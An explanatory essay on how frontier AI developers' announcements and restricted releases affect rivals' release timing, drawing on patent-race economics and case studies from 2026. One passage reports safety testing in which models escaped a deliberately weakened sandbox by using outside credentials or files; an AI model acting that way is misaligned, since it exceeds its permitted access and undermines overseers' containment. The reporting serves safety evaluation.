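# How a leading US AI developer's announcements and restricted releases affect the pace of rivals' releases

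## What does a developer disclose when it announces a model?

A handful of companies build the large AI models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When one of them has a stronger model, it usually announces it, and competitors read the announcement as closely as customers do. Some announcements come with a product that anyone can buy the same day. Others come with access for selected users only, because the developer fears the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. Whether these announcements and restrictions make rivals move faster, slower or no differently depends a good deal on what the developer revealed and how "faster" is defined.

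### What a rival can do with each kind of disclosure

The least a developer can disclose about a model is that it exists. Even this helps competitors, who no longer have to risk money finding out whether such a model is possible. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It cancelled the release after internal testing found that the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Rivals still learned that OpenAI had built a successor to its flagship model, and roughly why the company hadn't released it.

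Benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of test problems, show how far a model is ahead of or behind its rivals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the company's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, with its competitors. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. In a robotics simulation, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. An engineer at a rival company can see from these scores where Anthropic has probably found something new and where there is no need to hurry, but not how Anthropic did it. Some of the comparisons are rough. Anthropic ran the robotics test itself, and it notes that on one of the cybersecurity tests each company's scores come from different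 tasks.

In a system card, the developer reports how it tested a model and what risks it found. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, released on 17 November 2026, places both models at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the rules by which OpenAI ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which is a few months older. A rival can copy the design of the test to look for the same fault in its next model, and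 can infer from the drop that developers are able to reduce the fault. These disclosures probably save a rival more work on safety than on capability.

Of everything a developer could disclose, its methods would help a competitor most. These include the training data, the size of the model, the order of the training stages, and the techniques that worked. Launch announcements tend to give few of these details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pre-training is the long first run on text and other data, and reinforcement learning is practice on tasks with a reward for success. A rival can learn from the phrase where OpenAI put its effort, but nothing it could build from. Some announcements do contain hints about methods. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its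 strongest models had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and that it had not explicitly trained them for the task. This suggests to a competitor that general training was enough.

When a developer lets people use a model, rivals can learn things about it that no document contains. They can buy an account, test the model on their own problems and find out where it fails. In most of OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, its models roughly matched the best scores of Anthropic's models at a much lower price. Within two weeks, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most users' feedback was negative and that the model had great trouble working out what people wanted from it. That information would be useful to a competitor choosing what to improve next.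 The competitor could also train its own model on Astra's outputs, a practice known as distillation, which Anthropic tries to detect with filters on its own models.

Finally, a developer can release the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that together make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The weights don't show how the model was trained, so a company can have a perfect copy without knowing how to build the next version. The leading companies do not release the weights of their best models. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, scored the best models with downloadable weights at 32 on its index, compared with 58 for the leading model.

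### Announcing a model and letting people use it

A developer decides separately how much to disclose about a model and who can use it. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) publicly presented that model as the company's strongest on 28 October, when only some cybersecurity defenders could use it. Conversely, a paying ChatGPT user can use GPT-6.2 Astra all day without learning anything about how OpenAI trained it. A developer can also keep a finished model to itself. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers used the new model during testing to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If Anthropic had kept the model internal and published nothing, it would still have benefited from the model, but its rivals would have had nothing to react to.

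In a restricted release, only selected users get the model or its full capabilities. For example, security teams and life scientists apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes, and Anthropic vets the applicants.

A staged release widens in planned steps. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reported that Google planned to release Gemini 4 Carbon first to selected security specialists, then to trusted partners, and finally, on an unspecified date, to developers, companies and ordinary users. The general release came on 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement. A developer can also stage a release by model size, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released progressively larger versions of GPT-2.

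In a safeguarded general release, everyone gets the model, but filters block or redirect some uses. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model but differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a customer asks Fable to write an exploit for a software flaw or help with most kinds of biology research, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic can loosen or tighten these filters without retraining anything. Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version.

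Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that companies' published safety frameworks determine whether to deploy a model but not who should get access first. They model that choice as a game between a laboratory, a defender who finds and patches software flaws, and an attacker who exploits them. If the laboratory releases the model to everyone at once or to no one, the defender and attacker have the same generation of model, new or old. If the defender gets the new model first, the attacker has to use the older generation for a while. In their calculations, this option was best for both the defender and the laboratory, even after accounting for what the laboratory loses by waiting. The inputs are uncertain because a panel of language models, rather than human experts, estimated how capable each side would be. The game also includes only one laboratory. A competitor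 that sold an equally strong model to the public during the waiting period would end the defender's head start, so the value of a restricted release depends partly on how soon rivals catch up.

### From research to launch

Researchers begin with small experiments to find out what works. They then pre-train the model, which for the largest models uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and train it further on particular tasks. The developer tests the model, builds safeguards, lets its own staff and a few customers try it, and launches it.

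Developers seldom publish the dates of their training runs, but they disclose enough about the last steps before a release to rule out a quick reply to a competitor. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had spent "the past few months" improving safeguards, following its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the filters for a reward, and the payments company Stripe had used the model to migrate a codebase of 50 million lines. The UK government's AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR, and Frontier Design all tested Fable 5.2 before its release. A company that launches a new model within days of a rival's announcement almost certainly trained that model before the announcement.

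Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The next day, Google opened Carbon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google had already shown Carbon, with scores, twelve days before Anthropic's launch, so Anthropic's announcement cannot have caused Google to build it. The announcement could have affected when Google made Carbon available to everyone, but Google may also have chosen that day long before. The dates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

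Suppose a model reaches its full capability inside the company on day *c*, the first outside users get it on day *r*, everyone gets it on day *g*, and a rival makes an announcement on day *a*. The deployment lag is *r* − *c*. If *c* comes before *a*, the announcement cannot have affected the model's training, though it may still have affected *r* or *g*. For Carbon, *c* was no later than 28 October (leaving aside small adjustments afterwards), *r* was 28 October, *a* was 9 November and *g* was 10 November, so the announcement could have affected only *g*.

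"Pace" can therefore mean three things. Development pace is how fast a company gains new capabilities, measured by how soon one *c* follows another and how much better each model is than the last. Release timing is the choice of *r*. Breadth of access is how many people can use the model between *r* and *g*, and for which purposes. A company's pace can look quite different depending on which of these is measured. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released its first upgrade, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. During those 75 days, GPT-6.1 Astra reached internal testing and failed there, which a count of releases would miss. Any effect of a rival's announcement on development pace can show only in models that were still in training at the time or that the company began afterwards, and these usually arrive months later.

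A company can change its prices in a week in response to a rival, but it can't develop a new model that quickly. Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Eight days later, OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, or the match may be a coincidence.

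### Leaders and followers in late 2026

The leader is the developer with the most capable publicly known model, since a model can exist for a long time before anyone outside hears of it. In late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google traded the position. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October, one point above GPT-6 Astra. Carbon then took first place, and Fable 5.2 overtook it in the second week of November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had "changed hands again". Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra moved into second place a week later.

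| Developer | Model | Index score | Date of score | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 2026 | Everyone, with filters |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | November 2026 | Paying ChatGPT users and developers, with filters |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | November 2026 | Everyone, since 10 November |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October 2026 | Weights promised but not yet out at the time of the score |
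| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | October 2026 | Anyone can download it |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 2026 | Anyone can download it |

Anthropic's lead is narrower than the headline score suggests. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at its maximum effort setting, which costs $26.54 per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. One setting lower it scores 62, level with OpenAI. The order also changes with the measure. In September GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on an earlier edition of the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the index of the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it in software engineering, according to Lee's breakdown by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The most recent move concerned a restricted model.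 Yicai's *OpenAI正式推出新模型GPT-6.2 Cyber* (2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI was giving eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber, a version for security work.

The followers include Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Baidu in China. Several compete on price or openness. The week Fable 5.2 launched, Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks priced at $0.10 per million input tokens, and Baidu published the weights of a low-cost model.

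How far the followers are behind the leader is harder to measure than the table suggests. When Artificial Analysis released the fifth edition of its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. The firm had changed the tests, and 60% of the index now depends on private problems or unpublished answers, which developers cannot easily train for. Followers still led some of the nine tests in the new edition, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full on another.

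## Why might an announcement speed up or slow down rivals?

A leader's new scores can both encourage and discourage a follower. The leader has shown that the method works, so the follower's own attempt looks more promising, but the leader also got there first and may keep most of the customers. Economists have studied the discouragement since around 1980 and the encouragement since the early 1990s, mostly with mathematical models of companies racing for a patent. A patent race has one winner, whereas AI companies sell one model after another, so the patent-race models are a better guide to whether a rival might speed up or slow down than to how much.

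### Proof that a method works

Companies don't know in advance how hard a research problem is. Economists describe the difficulty with a hazard rate, which is the chance that a project succeeds in a given month if it hasn't succeeded already. Success takes ten months on average at a rate of 10% a month, and fifty months at 2%. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that firms that don't know their hazard rate become more pessimistic the longer they go without a success, spend less on research, and may leave the race.

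Suppose a company initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. After a year of failure, it should put the chance that it has the easier project at about 26%. If it then hears that a rival succeeded at the same project in its first month, its estimate should rise to about 64%. Continuing now looks much more worthwhile, even though the company has made no progress of its own.

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled how a rival's success at an intermediate stage of a project affects a firm that is behind. The firm becomes less likely to win, which discourages it, but it may also conclude that the project is easier than it had feared, which encourages it. Earlier models had included only the discouraging effect. In Choi's model, the firm's reaction depends on which effect is larger.

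An announcement can encourage a rival by showing that a method works, but the prospect of splitting the payoff with the leader can outweigh that encouragement. Suppose a project costs 10 and pays 20 if the method works. A rival that gives the method a 40% chance expects to earn 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2, so it stays out. If the leader then announces a working model and the rival's estimate rises to 90%, it expects to earn 0.9 × 20 − 10 = +8, so it enters. But if the announcement also shows that the leader will take half the payoff, the rival can win only 10. It then expects to earn 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so it stays out.

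The announcement's effect depends on these numbers. A rival that gives the method a 90% chance of working enters if it expects to keep more than about 56% of the prize. It also enters for half the prize if the leader discloses enough about its methods to cut the rival's cost from 10 to 7, which raises the expected value to +2. A rival that gave the method an 80% chance from the start would have entered without any announcement, since it needed only a 50% chance to break even.

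The last case is probably common in AI, where the leader's closest competitors often work along similar lines already. They learn little from another demonstration that larger models perform better, and more from a surprise such as Anthropic's disclosure that its general models had beaten specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. A company that had doubted the method or never considered it has the most reason to change its plans.

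Choi suggests that the model could also explain why companies sometimes shelve an innovation. A company that keeps a success quiet presumably leaves its rivals as pessimistic as before. A developer that announces an AI model but restricts access to it gives up this advantage. Its rivals can't test the AI model or train on its outputs, but they know it exists. If trusted outsiders have tested it, rivals also have little reason to doubt its scores.

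### Trying harder or giving up

A rival that is sure the method works must still decide whether the leader is worth chasing. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a follower's decision depends on whether it can hope to become the favourite at some point, and that a good chance of winning by luck is not enough.

In the simplest of three models by Fudenberg and colleagues, two firms work on the same invention, and one starts slightly earlier. The longer a firm has worked on it, the more likely it is to succeed at any moment. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both. Neither firm can work faster than the other, so the early starter always has more experience. If both carried on, the early starter would be the first to reach the point where it could expect to break even against a competitor,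 and from then on it would never quit. The follower can foresee that it would have to drop out later at a loss, so it drops out immediately, however small the head start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

This changes if the follower can overtake the leader. In the paper's second model, research has two stages, and the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. Then the original leader may be the one to drop out.

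In the third model, each firm sees its competitor's progress only after a delay. In every period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up. A follower that is one step behind might catch up before the leader can react, so both firms need to be unpredictable. Suppose the prize is 10, a sprint costs 2 and a single step costs 0.5, with the leader one step from the finish and the follower two. The follower would sprint and tie if the leader always took a single step, but would give up if the leader always sprinted, in which case the leader would be wasting money. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 60% of the time, and the follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise gives up.

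In this model of a race, the shorter the delay before the leader sees the follower's progress, the closer the follower has to be to stay in. As the delay approaches zero, any follower drops out. More openness can therefore end the race, but it has to be the follower's openness, because the leader needs to see the follower catching up in time to respond. A leader that announces its own AI model doesn't find out any sooner what its rivals are doing.

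Other economists looked at how hard the firms work while both are still in the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort increases as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up. If this is right, an announcement affects rivals mainly by correcting what they believed about the gap. A company that thought it was six months behind should ease off if it learns that the gap is twelve months, and speed up if it learns that the gap is only three.

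Economists disagree about whether followers ease off. In many of the earlier models, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so what it has already learned doesn't affect its behaviour. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets firms build up knowledge over time and finds that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up. The leader may hardly respond to its rivals. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor.

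The largest AI companies seem unlikely to give up. Giving up would make sense only if the market were too small for two companies and nobody could overtake the leader. Google and Anthropic overtook each other within weeks in autumn 2026, and several followers sell cheaper or more open models without leading. Discouragement is more plausible for a smaller company that is still deciding whether to pay to develop a frontier model. Such a company may well spend its research budget on something else, a possibility the theoretical models leave out because they include only one prize.

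### Telling customers to wait

A leader can also affect its rivals through their customers. If it announces a product before anyone can buy it, some customers may stop buying what is already on sale.

Suppose that, after subtracting the price, a rival's model is worth 3 a month to a customer and the leader's is worth 5, but the leader's won't be available for three months. Over a year, the rival's model is worth 12 × 3 = 36 and the leader's is worth 9 × 5 = 45, so a customer that has to choose one for the whole year waits. A customer that can switch could use the rival's model for three months and then the leader's for nine, which is worth 9 + 45 = 54 minus the cost of switching. That customer waits only if switching costs more than 9.

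Switching is especially hard for products that are more useful when other people use compatible ones. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that customers may stay with an old standard because switching is hardest for whoever leaves first, and that preannouncements can be critical to an innovation's success. Customers who wait for the new product don't add to the old one's user base. Most businesses can probably replace an AI model more easily than an operating system, so announcing an AI model should reduce rivals' sales less than announcing an operating system would, unless customers have signed long contracts or built their software around one company's tools.

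A restricted release is a preannouncement to everyone outside the selected group, and those customers may wait if they expect access soon. If the leader gives no date, they may face a longer wait. With a wait of nine months instead of three, the leader's model would be worth only 15 to the customer over the year, and even a customer that couldn't switch would buy from the rival. The rival then has an opening, meaning customers or attention it can win because the leader's model is unavailable. The same announcement can therefore reduce rivals' sales for a few weeks and increase them afterwards.

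A preannouncement can also be a bluff. In the software business, "vaporware" is a product that a company announces but may never deliver. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that wants to keep a competitor out of a new market when neither firm knows how large the market is. If the established firm announces a product, the competitor has to expect a rival product. But it may also infer that the established firm, which has looked into the market, thinks the market is a good one.

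The best strategy therefore depends on how well the established firm can forecast demand and how much it gains from telling customers early. If it forecasts badly and gains little, it bluffs, announcing a product it may not intend to develop. If it forecasts well and gains little, it stays silent even when it is developing the product, so that its competitor remains pessimistic. If it forecasts well and gains a lot, it announces its plans truthfully. The silent firm acts much like the firm in Choi's model that shelves an innovation, except that it withholds good news about demand rather than feasibility.

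A firm that bluffs about its next product also loses sales of its current one, because it is telling customers to wait. *Vaporware* (2008) weighs this loss against the harm to competitors and finds that bluffing is profitable only for a firm with a small market share and a product that would be much better than the existing one. This contradicts the usual view that dominant firms are the ones that bluff. In the model in Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm's paper, also titled *Vaporware* (2010), announcements cost nothing to make but can still give customers some information about quality, because the firm has a reputation to protect. An announcement can also provoke the competitors it was meant to scare off. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) weigh this risk against the benefits in their study of how preannouncements affect shareholder value.

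A leading AI developer that publishes a model's scores and lets outsiders test it would find it hard to bluff about whether the model exists, but could more easily bluff about when ordinary customers will get it. Even so, a missed date is weak evidence of a bluff. OpenAI, for example, had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the October release.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

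A company can also respond to a rival by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. The paper claims that the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking more risk. A larger µ makes skill matter more compared with risk-taking. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind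 who succeeds, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The team wins one time in *n* and then bears the extra risk, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

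If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to keep the second team from overtaking it. Suppose *e* = 1 and the lead is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just below 0.2 and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team would have to abandon safety entirely to win, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try. The leader therefore accepts a 60% risk of disaster because it knows how close its rival is. In general, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = lead/*e*, or complete safety if the lead is larger than *e*.

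In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. Then the weaker teams take more risk, but they seldom win. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

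Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that test their models on dozens of benchmarks are no longer that ignorant. For them, the useful comparison is between the last two columns, and the bottom row shows that openness sometimes reduces the danger. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a team that knows only its own capability always takes some risk, because its rival might be equally capable. If capabilities are public, a team that sees it is more than 0.5 ahead does not need to take any risk.

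An announcement that reveals a large lead could make the leader more careful, while one that reveals a close race could make it less careful. More teams make the race worse, with the 42% in the top row rising to 67% when there are five teams instead of two, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share information when skill matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep it private, but add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

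This model covers how much testing a company gives up to release first. It doesn't cover whether an announcement speeds up research, because its teams can't learn from one another or change how capable they are. The teams also choose only once. Secrecy may do more harm when companies can watch each other and adjust their speed over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden internal capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back together.

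### What each mechanism would look like from outside

These mechanisms lead to different behaviour, so the behaviour sometimes shows which one was at work. The table applies them to AI companies, which takes some guesswork, especially in the last column.

| What the rival concludes from the announcement | Research spending | Release dates | Choice of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | Rises, mostly at companies that had doubted it | Unchanged for finished models; new ones follow months later | Moves towards the leader's method or capability |
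| We are closer than we thought | Rises | Later models come sooner | Competes with the leader directly |
| We are too far behind | Falls, or goes to other projects | Frontier models come later or never | Cheaper, specialised or open-weight models |
| Our customers may wait for the leader | Little change at first | Finished models come out or are announced earlier | Offers what the leader isn't selling yet |
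| We can be first if we take more risk | Less goes to testing and safeguards | Finished models come out earlier | A similar model with weaker safeguards |

A rival that releases a strong model within days of an announcement can't have been reacting to proof that the method works. It may have been trying to keep its customers, or it may have cut its testing short. A system card with fewer evaluations than usual, or complaints from outside testers that they had too little time, would help to distinguish between the two. If the company tested as much as it normally does, it may have kept to its schedule.

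A rival's model that arrives six months or a year after an announcement could be a reaction to the proof that such a model is feasible, but the rival might have built it anyway. Spending is more informative if its timing is known. If, soon after an announcement, a company starts hiring for work it had previously ignored or abandons one research programme for another, it has probably learned something from the announcement. A company that only continues to spend more each year, as most large AI developers do, may have learned nothing. Finding out requires a statistical comparison with its earlier spending trend.

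If access is restricted, customers' behaviour can also help show which mechanism is at work. Rivals' sales should fall while customers expect the leader's model soon, and recover or grow if the wait is long. A proof of feasibility would not affect sales of existing models in this way. Discouragement is the hardest mechanism to detect, because companies rarely announce a decision not to build a model.

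## How can we tell whether an announcement changed the pace?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, "just one week after" Anthropic's latest model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The phrase is accurate and doesn't claim that one release caused the other, though readers could easily infer it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) does make a causal claim. It says OpenAI deployed its o3-mini model on 31 January 2025 in response to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released eleven days earlier as a match for OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI had already shown o3-mini on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and had said then that it planned to launch the model around the end of January. R1 might have changed what OpenAI charged for o3-mini, but it can't have been the reason the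 model existed and probably wasn't the reason for its release date.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose a leader has four rivals, each of which makes a notable release every 30 days on average, regardless of what the leader does. Together they average 4 × 7/30 = 0.93 releases a week. If releases are independent and equally likely on any day, the chance of at least one within seven days of the leader's announcement is 1 − exp(−0.93), or about 61%. Within 16 days it is about 88%.

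These numbers are invented, but they show that we should usually expect some rival to launch within a week of A's launch, even if no company reacts to another. A launch that soon is better evidence of a reaction if someone named the rival beforehand, because the chance that one particular rival would launch that week anyway is only about 21%. People normally pick the rival after seeing who launched.

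Real reactions would be hard to detect against this background. Even a large effect, such as rivals' releases becoming 50% more frequent for a week after each announcement, would raise the chance of a release that week only from 61% to about 75%. Detecting that difference would take around 90 announcements by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size).

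Companies also launch at conferences and avoid holidays, so releases bunch together more than the formula assumes. A company may move its launch away from a rival's to get more attention, which would hide a reaction.

Some launches are so close together that the second cannot be a reaction to the first, although its exact timing might be. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, according to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called them "dueling models". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* explains that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, so OpenAI had a working version well before that day.

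Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. By September 4, Artificial Analysis had ranked the two models first and second on its index. Neither company could have built its model in those two days, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 already included findings from METR's external testing.

### What short leads show

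Epoch AI has tracked which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, held by o1, was 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets GPT-4's long lead as showing how much time rivals needed to match an exceptional model, and the short leads since then as showing that competition has become fiercer. Both readings are reasonable, but neither requires any company to have reacted to another. If four developers each released a new model every 28 weeks, on evenly staggered schedules fixed years ahead, and each model was slightly better than every earlier one, the lead would change every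 seven weeks. Adding a fifth such developer would shorten the average lead to less than six weeks, even though none of the first four had sped up.

Some changes of lead were also between models from the same developer. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024, and its GPT-5 replaced o3-pro in August 2025. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of lead, however small. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a score of 161.00, just below the leader at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro, which had 161.29. The uncertainty around each score covers several points, so Fable 5 may have been the stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

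The record shows that several developers are closely matched and a new model seldom leads for long. Almost any announcement will therefore soon be followed by a rival's release that looks like a reply. The record would be better evidence that companies react to rivals if a company released models more often after losing the lead than before. Even then, a common cause such as a new generation of chips could have sped up everyone at once.

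### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

In July 2026, the leaders had a chance to react to a follower's announcement. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Within a day, it replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding (The Wire China, 2026). Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which led the Artificial Analysis index on launch day, ahead of Fable 5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*).

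Public evidence suggests that Anthropic had nearly finished Opus 5 before K3 appeared. It doesn't show whether K3 affected the launch date, though the timing looks like retaliation. Some commentators speculated that American companies keep trained models in reserve to release whenever a competitor advances. Taboga considers the sequence of events consistent with such a strategy but adds that "no public evidence confirms it".

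Anthropic can't have begun building Opus 5 in response to K3, because the model's *System Card* (2026) describes more work than a company could plausibly start and finish in eight days. The UK AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints (versions saved during training) on three simulated networks. Anthropic's staff used some snapshots of the model, and outside users tried others. Anthropic also summarised more than a million training transcripts to look for bad behaviour. The card doesn't give dates for any of this, so the latest day on which Opus 5 could have reached its full capability remains unknown.

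The card also makes it unlikely that Anthropic held a finished Opus 5 back for long. The model's knowledge runs to May 2026, so Anthropic was still adding training data that spring and can't have finished the model in the winter. That left less than three months before release for the rest of the training, the pilots and the safety tests. Opus 5 may still have been ready a few days or weeks before its release.

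Signs of an upcoming model also appeared before K3. A model labelled "Claude Honeycomb EAP" reportedly appeared in the coding tool Cursor around 8 or 9 July and vanished within hours. Jessie (2026), in *Is Claude Opus 5 Coming?*, explained why people thought this was Opus 5 but called the link an inference, since Anthropic had not confirmed it. By 15 July, Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* was discussing a prediction, from someone who had studied the leak, that the model would arrive by the end of the month. Valletta Software warned that this was not a schedule, but the prediction turned out to be right, which is some evidence that Anthropic was already heading for a July launch. Honeycomb reportedly handed risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as Opus 5 does, but another Claude model with similar filters could have done the same.

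Anthropic was also releasing models so often that a launch soon after K3 would have been unsurprising. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* counted Opus 5 as the company's fourth model in under two months. Opus 4.8 had come out on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June and Sonnet 5 at the end of June. Including Opus 5, the average gap was 19 days. At that rate, the chance of a new Anthropic model in the eight days after any given date is about 34%. If the gaps had been regular, the next model would have been due around 19 July. Taboga also mentions Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash among the releases that followed K3, so the chance of a release by any rival matters too. With four rivals as active as those in the earlier example, the chance of at least one release within eight days is about 66%.

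Moonshot had its own reason to choose 16 July. China's annual World AI Conference was about to take place in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping spoke there in favour of open-source AI the next day, and Moonshot exhibited K3. A competitor could have guessed that Chinese companies would launch something that week and timed its own launch accordingly. In that case Anthropic could have reacted to K3 before Moonshot announced it, and we couldn't infer from the order of the two launches which company was responding to the other.

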